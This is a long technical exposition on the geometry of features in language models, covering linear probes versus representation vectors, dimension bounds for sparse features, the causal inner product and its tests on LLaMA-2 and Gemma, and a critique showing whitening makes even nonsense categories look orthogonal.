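All the toy models use the same vector to write a feature and to read it. A transformer can use different vectors, because it writes to the residual stream and reads from it with different matrices. Garg and colleagues show how much difference this makes.

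Take "cat" and "happy" again, now with representation vectors of length one:

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8)

Their cosine is 0.6, so they are 53 degrees apart. A text about a happy cat has the activation vector (1.6, 0.8). Reading it with the representation vectors themselves gives 1.6 for both features, when the correct value is 1. Now take these probe vectors instead:

b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25)

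The readings are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector, as in the first version of the example, so the overlap between the representation vectors does not affect the readings. If small errors are acceptable, the probes only need to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors.

Overlap makes the readings more sensitive to noise. Both probes have length √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so if the activation contains random noise of equal size in every direction, the error in each reading is 1.25 times what it would be with orthogonal features. In general, two unit representation vectors with cosine c need probes of length 1/√(1 − c²). The length is 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99, but only 1.005 for a cosine of 0.1. Noise therefore creates strong pressure to avoid nearly parallel features, but almost no pressure to widen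 an angle from 84 degrees to 90.

At most d features can be read perfectly. With m > d features, some products bᵢ · aⱼ with i ≠ j must be nonzero whatever the probes are, because a table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, and a perfect table would have rank m. Separate probes still reduce the error. For three independently varying features at 120 degrees in a plane, Shi and colleagues' formulas give a total squared error of 1.5 times the variance of one feature when the representation vectors serve as probes, and 1 times with the best separate probes. The error can be much lower only if most features are inactive at any one time.

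### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions are enough in that sparse case. They assume that at most k of the m features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and they require every reading to be within ε of the true value for every combination of active features.

For an upper bound, choose m unit vectors whose cosines are all smaller than ε/k, and use each one as its own probe. At most k features interfere with any reading, so the total interference is less than k × ε/k = ε. By the packing result in the previous section, enough such vectors exist once d is proportional to

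(k/ε)² log m

The lower bound is harder because it has to cover every choice of probes. The table of products bᵢ · aⱼ has entries close to 1 on its diagonal and rank at most d. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, the table must also have a large entry off the diagonal. This applies to any large subset of the features, so every such subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that there are many interfering pairs, enough for some probe to overlap by more than ε/k with 2k different features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active makes the reading wrong by more than ε. It follows that for a fixed ε, d must be at least proportional to

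(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

which nearly matches the upper bound.

Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The decoder finds the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions this method needs, but roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading. Adding an offset and a ReLU to each dot product does not reduce the dimensions linear reading needs, because thresholding the ReLU's output is equivalent to thresholding the dot product. The opposite pair did better than a linear readout because it was judged by its average error, whereas these bounds cover every combination of active features.

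Many of the required dimensions are needed to cover every combination of active features. Vompa shows that if the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed beforehand, about k log m dimensions are enough for accurate linear reading with high probability. Suppose there are a million features, ten of them active, with no noise and an error tolerance of 0.5. About 1,500 dimensions are enough under Vompa's bound for a 99% chance that every reading is accurate, while the construction that covers every combination uses about 22,000. A network that reads common combinations well and occasionally fails on rare ones could therefore need far fewer dimensions than the k² result suggests.

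### Nearly parallel features that read correctly

The construction for the upper bound uses nearly orthogonal representation vectors, but Garg and colleagues give another that does not. Start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁ to cₘ, one for each feature, and add two more, a* and b*. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*

Since a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, the product bᵢ · aⱼ is close to cᵢ · cⱼ. It is about 1 when i and j are the same feature and about 0 otherwise, so the probes work. But each vector has a squared length of about 10, of which 9 comes from the part shared by all vectors of its type. Any two representation vectors therefore have a cosine of about 9/10, an angle of about 26 degrees, and so do any two probes. A feature's probe and its representation vector have a cosine of only about 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees.

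Someone who measured the angles between features in such a network would conclude that it hardly separated them, even though it reads each one accurately. Two additional dimensions are enough for this arrangement, because if a* and b* each get their own dimension, bᵢ · aⱼ exactly equals cᵢ · cⱼ. The vectors again have to be longer, with their length rising from 1 to about 3.2.

Limiting that length brings orthogonality back. Garg and colleagues prove that if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and the readings are exact, the cosine between any two representation vectors is at most

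√(1 − 1/γ⁴)

In the cat example, we can lengthen the representation vectors and shorten the probes by the same factor, without changing any reading, until all four vectors have length √1.25, about 1.12. The formula then gives √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, which is the cosine in the example, so the bound can't be improved in general.

When γ is 1, the bound is zero, and all features must be orthogonal. But vectors only 5% longer can have a cosine of 0.42, which is an angle of 65 degrees. If readings can be off by 0.1, two representation vectors can also be 69 degrees apart, even when every vector has length one.

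Real networks have no hard limit of this kind, but weight decay penalises length. For two independent features that the network reads exactly, the smallest possible sum of squared lengths is 25% higher at a cosine of 0.6 than at zero, but only 0.5% higher at a cosine of 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours nearly orthogonal features over strongly overlapping ones, as long as the features are not correlated, but gives exact orthogonality almost no advantage over near orthogonality.

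### Which vector a researcher has found

A trained probe approximates bᵢ, but claims about how a network arranges its features are usually about aᵢ. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with linear decoders trained on brain recordings. A decoder can put weight on a source that carries no relevant signal because this cancels noise the source shares with other sources. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* corrects for this with a method from Haufe and colleagues (2014), which multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings.

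The method also works on the cat example. If "cat" and "happy" vary independently with variance one, the covariance matrix of the activations has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by the probe (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), the representation vector for "cat". If the features are correlated, the product is a mixture of their representation vectors.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared two ways of finding a direction in a language model's activations for telling whether a statement is true. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, tilts its vector to avoid interference from other features. Subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones estimates the representation vector. Both methods classified statements about equally well. The researchers then added each vector to LLaMA-2-13B's activations to make the model treat false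 statements as true. A score of 0 meant no effect and 1 meant a complete switch. With directions learned from statements about cities, the logistic regression vector scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77. For the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The smaller model's results are what one would expect if truth overlapped with other features, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

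A probe can also diverge from the representation vector for reasons unrelated to overlap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. An ordinary least-squares probe weights each principal direction of the activations by that direction's covariance with the birth year divided by its variance, so a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a chance correlation. Their least-squares probe was nearly orthogonal to a direction trained to change the model's answer. Replacing one person's value along the probe with another's left the average squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The same replacement along a probe trained with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for the direction trained to change the answer.

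The angle between two probes can therefore mislead in either direction. In the construction with a* and b*, probes 26 degrees apart read their features separately. But two least-squares probes for unrelated properties could be nearly orthogonal only because they fit different noise.

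## The causal inner product and orthogonal concept hierarchies

Stretching an attention head's queries and shrinking its keys to compensate is one example of how we can change a network's activations without changing its output. More generally, suppose a layer produces the activation vector f and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. If we replace f with Af and W with WA⁻¹, for some invertible matrix A, the result is still WA⁻¹Af = Wf. But unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the space, some angles between directions will change.

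The last step of a language model shows this in two dimensions. The model turns a text x into a *context vector* λ(x), the activation vector at its final layer, and stores an *output-word vector* γ(y) for each token y. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the token's score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Take two English words and their French translations:

| Word | Output-word vector | After a change of coordinates |
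|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The change subtracts each word vector's second coordinate from its first. To compensate, we add each context vector's first coordinate to its second, so (2, −1) becomes (2, 1). The four scores are 0, 2, 1 and 3 before and after the change. Going from a male word to a female one adds (1, 0) in both versions. Going from English to French adds (1, 1) in the first version and (0, 1) in the second, so the angle between the two concepts goes from 45 degrees to 90, which makes them orthogonal. Other changes of coordinates would give any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

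Yao and colleagues list the properties that every such change preserves, including the dimension of a subspace and the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Angles are not among these properties, so a claim about angles needs a reason to prefer one inner product.

One option is to accept the coordinates that training produced. Training depends partly on the coordinates, since weight decay depends on the lengths of vectors. Yao and colleagues agree that the resulting angles are facts about one trained network, but they want to see the same angles across training runs before anyone attributes them to something more general. The other option is to choose an inner product based on a principle.

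### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose the inner product based on which concepts can vary independently. They define a concept by *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male–female, the pairs include (king, queen) and (man, woman). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with the four words in the table. English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because they cannot vary independently.

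If a concept has a linear representation, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point in the same direction, γ_W. This direction is a probe vector for context vectors. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

which is a positive multiple of λ · γ_W. Park and colleagues regard γ_W as close to an ideal probe. If French texts happened to be mostly about men, an ordinary trained probe could learn that correlation, but γ_W would not include it.

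Editing a context requires a second vector, λ_W. Adding it should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". By the formula above, λ_W must satisfy λ_W · γ_W > 0, and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z. In the first version of the table, the probe vectors are (1, 0) for female and (1, 1) for French, so the vectors to add are (1, −1) for female and (0, 1) for French. This is the same arrangement as in the "cat" and "happy" example.

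These zeros hold in any coordinates, because each one comes from pairing a context vector with an output-word vector. They don't make the two probes orthogonal to each other. Park and colleagues get that by definition. A *causal inner product* is a rule

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where the matrix M gives every pair of causally separable concepts the product ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0. In the example, M can have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It has a second useful property. Multiplying the female probe (1, 0) by M gives (1, −1), and multiplying the French probe (1, 1) gives (0, 1), so M turns each probe vector into the corresponding representation vector. Park and colleagues prove that this holds generally if there are enough separable concepts. It lets researchers build editing vectors from word pairs, which are much easier to find than pairs of texts that differ in exactly one respect.

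For any set of d or fewer linearly independent directions in a d-dimensional space, some inner product makes them all orthogonal, because a change of coordinates can put each direction on its own axis. Orthogonality under a causal inner product is therefore not in itself a discovery about the model. It could be one if the inner product is computed without any knowledge of the concepts and still makes the causally separable ones orthogonal.

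### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues get such an inner product by assuming that, for separable concepts W and Z, the readings λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ are uncorrelated when a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, if we learn that a random word is French, we still know little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the list of tokens, and the two concepts may well be correlated in actual text.

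Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the output-word vectors. Since λ_W = Mγ_W, the covariance of the two readings is

γ_WᵀMΣMγ_Z

If M = Σ⁻¹, this simplifies to γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, which is the inner product of the two concepts. Uncorrelated readings and orthogonal concepts are then the same condition. The estimate is therefore

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

which amounts to whitening the output-word vectors and taking the ordinary dot product.

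For the four words in the table, Σ has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse is exactly four times the matrix M above, so the formula makes the two concepts orthogonal without any information about which words are French or female. This works because each combination of language and gender occurs equally often. If we remove "reine" from the vocabulary, the same formula puts the concepts 60 degrees apart. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no output-word vector.

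The derivation also assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are d mutually separable concepts with linearly independent directions. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, d is 4,096. Even under these assumptions, the scale of each concept remains free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the scales, and they set them all to one. Different choices keep those concepts orthogonal but change the angles between their combinations, just as stretching a square along one side keeps its sides perpendicular but not its diagonals.

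### What the LLaMA-2 experiments measured

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on this model, including verb endings, plurals, capitalisation and language pairs. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences across 4 to 63 word pairs. To check that the pairs agreed, they compared each pair's difference with the average of the others. For every concept except "thing and its part", the differences aligned much better than those of random word pairs.

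Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, which is also expected by chance for whitened vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues also checked that the readings of separable concepts were uncorrelated across all 32,000 tokens. But with M = Σ⁻¹, the covariance of these readings equals the inner product, so the check adds no evidence.

The overlaps are more informative, and they appeared in blocks, mainly among the verb concepts and among the language pairs. Some of the overlap comes from shared words. Both "accept–accepts" and "accept–accepted" subtract the vector for "accept", which alone would give them a cosine of about 0.5. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the same method to 28 language contrasts in three newer models. It acknowledges that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality and concentrates on the exceptions,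 which follow known relationships between languages.

Park and colleagues also compared their causal inner product with the ordinary dot product. To their surprise, most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the dot product too. The main exception was the contrast between frequent and infrequent words, which overlapped with many separable concepts under the dot product but not under the causal inner product. In Google's Gemma-2B, the dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings at all, while the causal inner product still did. The choice of inner product therefore matters in practice. But whitening also reduces chance overlap, so causal separability may not be the reason for the improvement.

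The editing experiment measures the same geometry again, although it looks like a stronger test. Using prompts such as "Long live the", Park and colleagues added increasing multiples of the male–female vector Σ⁻¹γ_W to the context vector. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. Because the edit happens after the last layer, no later computation acts on it. For any prompt, the change in log-odds is exactly the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two output-word vectors. The experiment therefore cannot show whether earlier layers keep the concepts separate. Such edits also don't guarantee control over longer outputs. *When Language Representations Interact* reports systematic shifts in log-odds but only limited control over the generated text.

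Three of the same researchers have since argued that no single inner product is adequate. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two context vectors by how much their predictions differ. For small changes, this distance depends on the covariance of the output-word vectors, weighted by each token's probability in that context. The causal inner product, applied to context vectors, uses the same covariance but weights every token equally, so the two match in a context where all tokens are equally likely. In other contexts they can differ considerably, because a prediction usually concentrates on a few words.

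In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe vector for third-person verbs in the usual way moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" before it reached the target. Park, Nief and colleagues instead moved the average predicted output-word vector along the probe, which transferred probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". On this view, the right geometry for an edit depends on the model's next-word predictions.

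### Vectors for categories

Many features, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite, so we can't list pairs of words that differ only in that feature. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to such features, again using whitened output-word vectors, written g(y). It defines a category as a set of words and a subcategory as a subset of that set.

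They require that adding v_animal, the vector for "animal", to a context vector raises the probability of an animal word. Adding it must not affect any concept separable from "animal", or any choice within the category, such as mammal against bird. If it also made mammals more likely relative to birds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This definition requires that adding v_animal leave the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged. The change in log-odds is v_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)), so this dot product must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same dot product with v_animal, and all other words share a different value. We can shift the origin so that the value for non-animals is zero, and choose the length of v_animal so that the value for animals is |v_animal|². Park and colleagues expect the values in a trained model to cluster around these two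 targets, not to match them exactly.

With lengths fixed, vectors can be subtracted, and the main theorem is about the differences. It states that

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

so whatever distinguishes "bird" from "animal" is orthogonal to "animal". The proof looks at the dot product of v_bird − v_animal with each word. It is zero for non-animals, one constant for birds and another for all other animals. The vector therefore represents a choice within the category, bird against other animals. By definition, adding v_animal must leave that choice unchanged. In the whitened space a concept's probe and representation vectors coincide, so leaving the choice unchanged means having a dot product of zero with its vector.

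The same reasoning applies to mammals. Subtracting the two equations gives

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_bird) = 0

so the contrast between mammals and birds is also orthogonal to "animal". Park and colleagues derive two further results. The contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds, and successive refinements, such as animal to mammal and mammal to dog, are orthogonal to each other.

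For example, the vectors could be (2, 0, 0) for animal, (2, 1, 0) for mammal and (2, 0, 1) for bird. Mammal and bird are only 37 degrees apart because they share the animal component. Their difference, (0, 1, −1), is orthogonal to the animal vector. This is a form of group orthogonality, in which the features overlap heavily but the components that distinguish them lie in a separate subspace. Park and colleagues suggest that this structure could make "animal", "mammal" and "bird" hard for sparse autoencoders to disentangle.

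"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" represents a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, by the *polytope* whose corners are the values' vectors. It proves that this polytope is a simplex if the model can produce any combination of probabilities for the mutually exclusive values, so three values form a triangle. If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. But almost any three points form a triangle, so finding one is weak evidence. A more demanding prediction is that individual words, projected into the space of the polytope, gather at its corners. In Gemma-2B, the words gathered near the corners, with some spread.

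### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of "is a" relations. They kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

They estimated each category's vector with a version of *linear discriminant analysis*, which finds a direction onto which the category's words have similar projections, far from zero. The direction is C⁻¹m, where m is the average of the category's whitened word vectors and C is their covariance matrix, adjusted because most categories have fewer words than the space has dimensions. The vector's length is the average projection of the category's words onto that direction.

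In the first test, Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The theory predicts that the projection, divided by the vector's squared length, is 1 for words in the category and 0 for random words. The averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the output-word vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, the average for the held-out words dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that words in a WordNet category share a component, since the fitted vectors also worked for words that weren't used to fit them.

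The similarity between related categories supports the same conclusion. The original vectors for mammal and bird have a substantial cosine similarity, as expected from their shared animal component, but the vectors for sibling categories became nearly orthogonal after shuffling.

In another test, they added the vector for one contrast and measured the change in log-odds, both for that contrast and for one inside the category. The table gives means and standard deviations over all word pairs:

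| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast inside the category | Change in the inner contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the inner contrasts barely changed. Individual word pairs changed more. The standard deviation was 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. As in the earlier editing experiment, these figures are dot products between vectors and do not depend on the prompt.

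### The orthogonality test and its controls

The direct test of the theorem measures the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. This cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, but the first version of the study had few baselines for comparison. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Kiho Park, the study's first author, agreed in a reply that the baselines had been insufficient, and the second version added three controls.

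The first control replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. Park takes this as evidence that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result, but the control is weak. If u and v are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between u − v and v is about −0.71 in any high-dimensional space, because v appears in both. The control shows that a child's vector overlaps with its parent's, which would also happen if both vectors were averages over some of the same words.

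The second control kept the real parents but shuffled the word vectors. A "child" might then be {dog, sandwich, running}, and its "parent" would be the same three words plus {France, scientist, diamond}. The cosines stayed close to zero, so nested sets of unrelated words also pass the test.

Park and colleagues explain why with a short calculation that uses averages in place of their estimator. Let a be the average vector of the n words in the child, and b the average of the m other words in the parent. The parent's vector is (na + mb)/(n + m), and child minus parent is a multiple of a − b. Their dot product is proportional to

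n|a|² − m|b|² + (m − n)(a · b)

After whitening and shuffling, word vectors have squared lengths of about d and are almost orthogonal. Averaging n of them gives a squared length of about d/n, so n|a|² and m|b|² are both about d and cancel. The last term is close to zero because a and b have no words in common.

The third control broke this cancellation by fitting each category on its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosines for the real categories stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled categories moved to about −0.2, far outside the chance range for unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions. The same approximation gives a similar value. If the full parent category has N words, the dot product between the child and parent vectors is still about d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N), so the difference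 between child and parent points slightly away from the parent. The expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

The third control is the most convincing of the three, and Park and colleagues conclude from it that the orthogonality reflects semantic hierarchy. It does show that the nesting of word sets is not the whole explanation, but it may add little to the held-out projections. Suppose every animal word, including those left out of the fit, has a dot product of |v_animal|² with v_animal. Then the average of *any* set of animal words has the same dot product, and subtracting v_animal from that average leaves a vector orthogonal to v_animal. This would hold for mammals, and equally for animals whose names begin with "b". The control therefore supports the claim that animal words share a common component of roughly equal strength,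 but gives much less support to the claim that the model treats "mammal" as a refinement of "animal".

Whitening makes word vectors uncorrelated and roughly equal in length. Without it, the real categories in Gemma-2B were not orthogonal to their refinements, which Park and colleagues present as evidence for the causal inner product. But the calculation for shuffled words also depends on whitening, so this result does not favour either explanation. The verb hierarchy in Gemma-2B and the noun hierarchy in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave results similar to those for Gemma's nouns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation of the geometry that does not assume the model needs orthogonal concepts.

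All these tests concern the output-word vectors. The causal inner product relies on the direct link between those vectors and the final activation, and Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only there. The method also covers only concepts whose words are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits by studying hierarchies in intermediate layers, including names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

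## Why nonsense categories also come out orthogonal

Park and colleagues added their shuffled-word controls after Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code, with the same settings, on inputs with no hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that changing only the words or the model gave much the same pictures, and calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". That criticism is right about the pictures, but the tests on held-out words have to be judged separately.

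### Emotions, toasters and an untrained model

The plots show the whole vocabulary in a plane defined by two category vectors, such as those for animal and mammal. Words for mammals have high values on both axes, words for other animals have high values only on the animal axis, and the rest of the vocabulary lies near the origin.

Golechha and colleagues first replaced the animals with emotions. They used ChatGPT to generate lists of words for joy ("bliss", "relief"), sadness ("anguish", "nostalgia") and four other emotions. The joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis, as non-mammals do on the mammal axis, although the researchers had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

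Next they made five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, including one that begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plot again looked like the one for animals, and the categories formed simplices. Finally, they went back to the animal words but replaced Gemma-2B's output-word vectors with a random, untrained matrix. The orthogonality and the polytopes were still there.

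A reader of an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, suspected that ChatGPT's "random" words weren't random enough and repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but the corners were closer to the center than they were for animals.

### Bleggs and rubes

A six-token example shows how meaningless categories can satisfy the theorem. The tokens a to f lie in a six-dimensional space, and we assume that whitening makes their vectors orthogonal and gives them length one. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, token a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

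Golechha and colleagues use a + b + c as the vector for "blegg". This works for two of the theorem's three equations that they check. The contrast between lant and nant, a − b, is orthogonal to "blegg" and also to the contrast between bleggs and rubes. But the remaining equation, that "blegg" is orthogonal to lant minus blegg, fails for the sum:

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

The average, (a + b + c)/3, is orthogonal to the difference between a and the average, because its dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3. It is also the vector the theory requires, since a category vector's squared length must equal its dot product with each member. With this correction, the example works as Golechha and colleagues intended. Any consistent way of nesting the six tokens satisfies the theorem, so the equations can't show whether a model uses the categories.

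### What whitening does to a vocabulary

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. To see what whitening does in general, let V be the number of tokens and d the number of dimensions. Put the output-word vectors, minus their mean, in the rows of a matrix X. Their covariance matrix is Σ = XᵀX/V, and the whitened vectors are the rows of XΣ^(−1/2). The table of all their dot products is

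XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ = V · X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = V · P

Each column of X is a list with one number per token, and the matrix P projects such lists onto the span of these columns. The whitened dot products therefore depend only on that span, so whitening discards all other information about the original lengths and angles.

Suppose first that V is at most d, as in the six-token example. The centered vectors add up to zero but can otherwise be independent, in which case the columns of X span every list of numbers that sums to zero. (Σ then has no inverse, so we use its pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance.) P is now the same for every model. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 1/V and all its other entries are −1/V, so every pair of tokens has a cosine of

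−1/(V − 1)

For six tokens this cosine is −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. Golechha and colleagues describe the vectors as exactly orthogonal, which is true only without centering. Their conclusion still holds with centering, because all the vectors still have equal lengths and equal dot products, and the three equations hold exactly for averages. However, centering makes the vectors for "blegg" and "rube" point in opposite directions, because the six token vectors then add up to zero.

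Now suppose that V is much larger than d. A projection matrix satisfies P² = P, so the squares of the entries in row i add up to the diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries add up to d. If the whitened vectors all have about the same length, each diagonal entry is about d/V, and the average squared cosine between a token and the others is

(V − d) / (d(V − 1))

This equals the smallest average squared overlap possible for V unit vectors in d dimensions, so whitening minimizes that average whatever the model has learned. For Gemma-2B, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.022, which random vectors would also give.

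Whitened lengths vary in practice, but a related result doesn't depend on any assumption about them. By the definition of whitening, the tokens' dot products with any unit vector in the whitened space have mean zero and standard deviation one across the vocabulary. A typical token has a length of √2,048, or about 45, so nearly every token is almost orthogonal to any chosen direction, whether or not that direction represents a real category such as "mammal".

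### Words that define their own axes

High dimension explains why unrelated words gather around the origin, but not why "toaster" and "penguin" stand out together from the other words. A reader of the critique pointed out that the mammal words are used to calculate both the mammal vector and the animal vector, so they would end up in the upper right whatever the model had learned. The reader asked why anyone would expect the plot of nonsense words to look different.

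We can work out how large this effect is. Let a be the average of n unrelated whitened words. Its squared length is about d/n. The dot product of a with one of its own words is also about d/n, nearly all of it from that word's dot product with itself. Dividing by the length of a gives the word's position along the axis:

√(d/n)

With 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, this is 4.5. Words outside the category average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so any category of this size, even a nonsense one, stands out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary.

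The second axis of the plots needs care too. The reader first took it to be the mammal vector and later corrected this from the code, which seems to use only the part of the mammal vector that is perpendicular to the animal vector. For five unrelated categories of 100 words, the same arithmetic then predicts these average positions:

| Words | First axis (all five categories) | Second axis ("random 1") |
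|---|---|---|
| In "random 1" | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| In the other four categories | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Elsewhere in the vocabulary | 0 | 0 |

The spread around each position is about 1, so words in the other four categories scatter around a value slightly below zero on the second axis. Joy words should do nearly the same on the sadness axis, even if the model has learned nothing about emotions. The reader's objection is therefore correct, and the plots are weak evidence both for Park and colleagues' theory and for the claim that joy and sadness are unrelated in the model.

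Chance can also produce the polytopes. Golechha and colleagues note that in a high-dimensional space, a new random vector almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The hull of fewer than d points is flat, like a triangle in three dimensions, so it has no volume for the new vector to land in. With more points than dimensions the hull can have volume, but a theorem by Bárány and Füredi implies that in 2,048 dimensions it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ categories before a new one was likely to land inside. Any realistic set of category vectors therefore forms a polytope with every category at a corner. The theory also predicts that words gather at the corner for their own category. But the same √(d/n) effect moves words closer to a corner they helped to compute, and Park and colleagues held out no words for this plot.

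They also used all the words for the editing test, where adding a plant-to-animal vector of length one raised the log-odds of animal words by 5.13 ± 1.17. For two lists of unrelated words, with n₀ and n₁ words, the expected change is

√(d/n₀ + d/n₁)

Two nonsense lists of 156 words each would therefore also give about 5.1. The other two contrasts changed by 9.8 and 14.4, more than the 9.0 that unrelated words with vectors of typical length would give even at the minimum category size of 50 words. The test for side effects is less informative because adding *any* vector of length one would give a similar result. Changes in the inner contrasts, such as mammal to reptile, averaged close to zero with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5, while any such vector changes the log-odds between two random tokens by 0 ± 1.4.

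### What whitening leaves free

Whitening fixes the average squared overlap between tokens but doesn't determine which tokens overlap. Small overlaps among related words can strongly affect category vectors.

Consider 100 unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0.05. Any two of them are typically about 87 degrees apart, which looks like nothing. The squared length of their average is

(100 + 9,900 × 0.05) / 100² = 0.06

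For 100 unrelated vectors it would be 0.01. So most of the first average is something the words share, while the second is what remains after unrelated vectors mostly cancel. The first average is also about 2.4 times as long, which would explain why the random tokens in the replication formed a smaller simplex than the animals.

Suppose a sibling category of the same kind is added, and words from different categories have an average cosine of 0.03. The two category vectors then have a cosine of 0.03/0.06, or about 0.5, which puts them only about 60 degrees apart even though the words themselves are almost orthogonal.

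Whitening does little to prevent this. In a vocabulary the size of Gemma's, the squared cosines between one token and all the others add up to about 124. A cosine of 0.05 with each of 99 related words accounts for 0.25 of that total, or 0.2%.

Golechha and colleagues write that, to exceed the chance baseline, vectors would have to be clearly closer to orthogonal than 1/√d. But related categories can also exceed it by overlapping more than they would by chance, as the WordNet tests found for sibling categories. Neither an untrained matrix nor a nonsense list can pass the test on held-out words. In a nonsense list, toaster and penguin provide no information about where cactus lies.

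The evidence therefore still supports the claim that words in a category share a component. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a category is orthogonal to whatever distinguishes its subcategories, because nonsense categories also come out orthogonal unless researchers fit the category and the subcategory on different words.

### Should joy and sadness be opposites?

The emotion test assumes that opposite meanings should have opposite vectors. Park replied that the plot contains no information about the joy vector, because Golechha and colleagues never estimated it. Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors, an angle of 77 degrees. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68.

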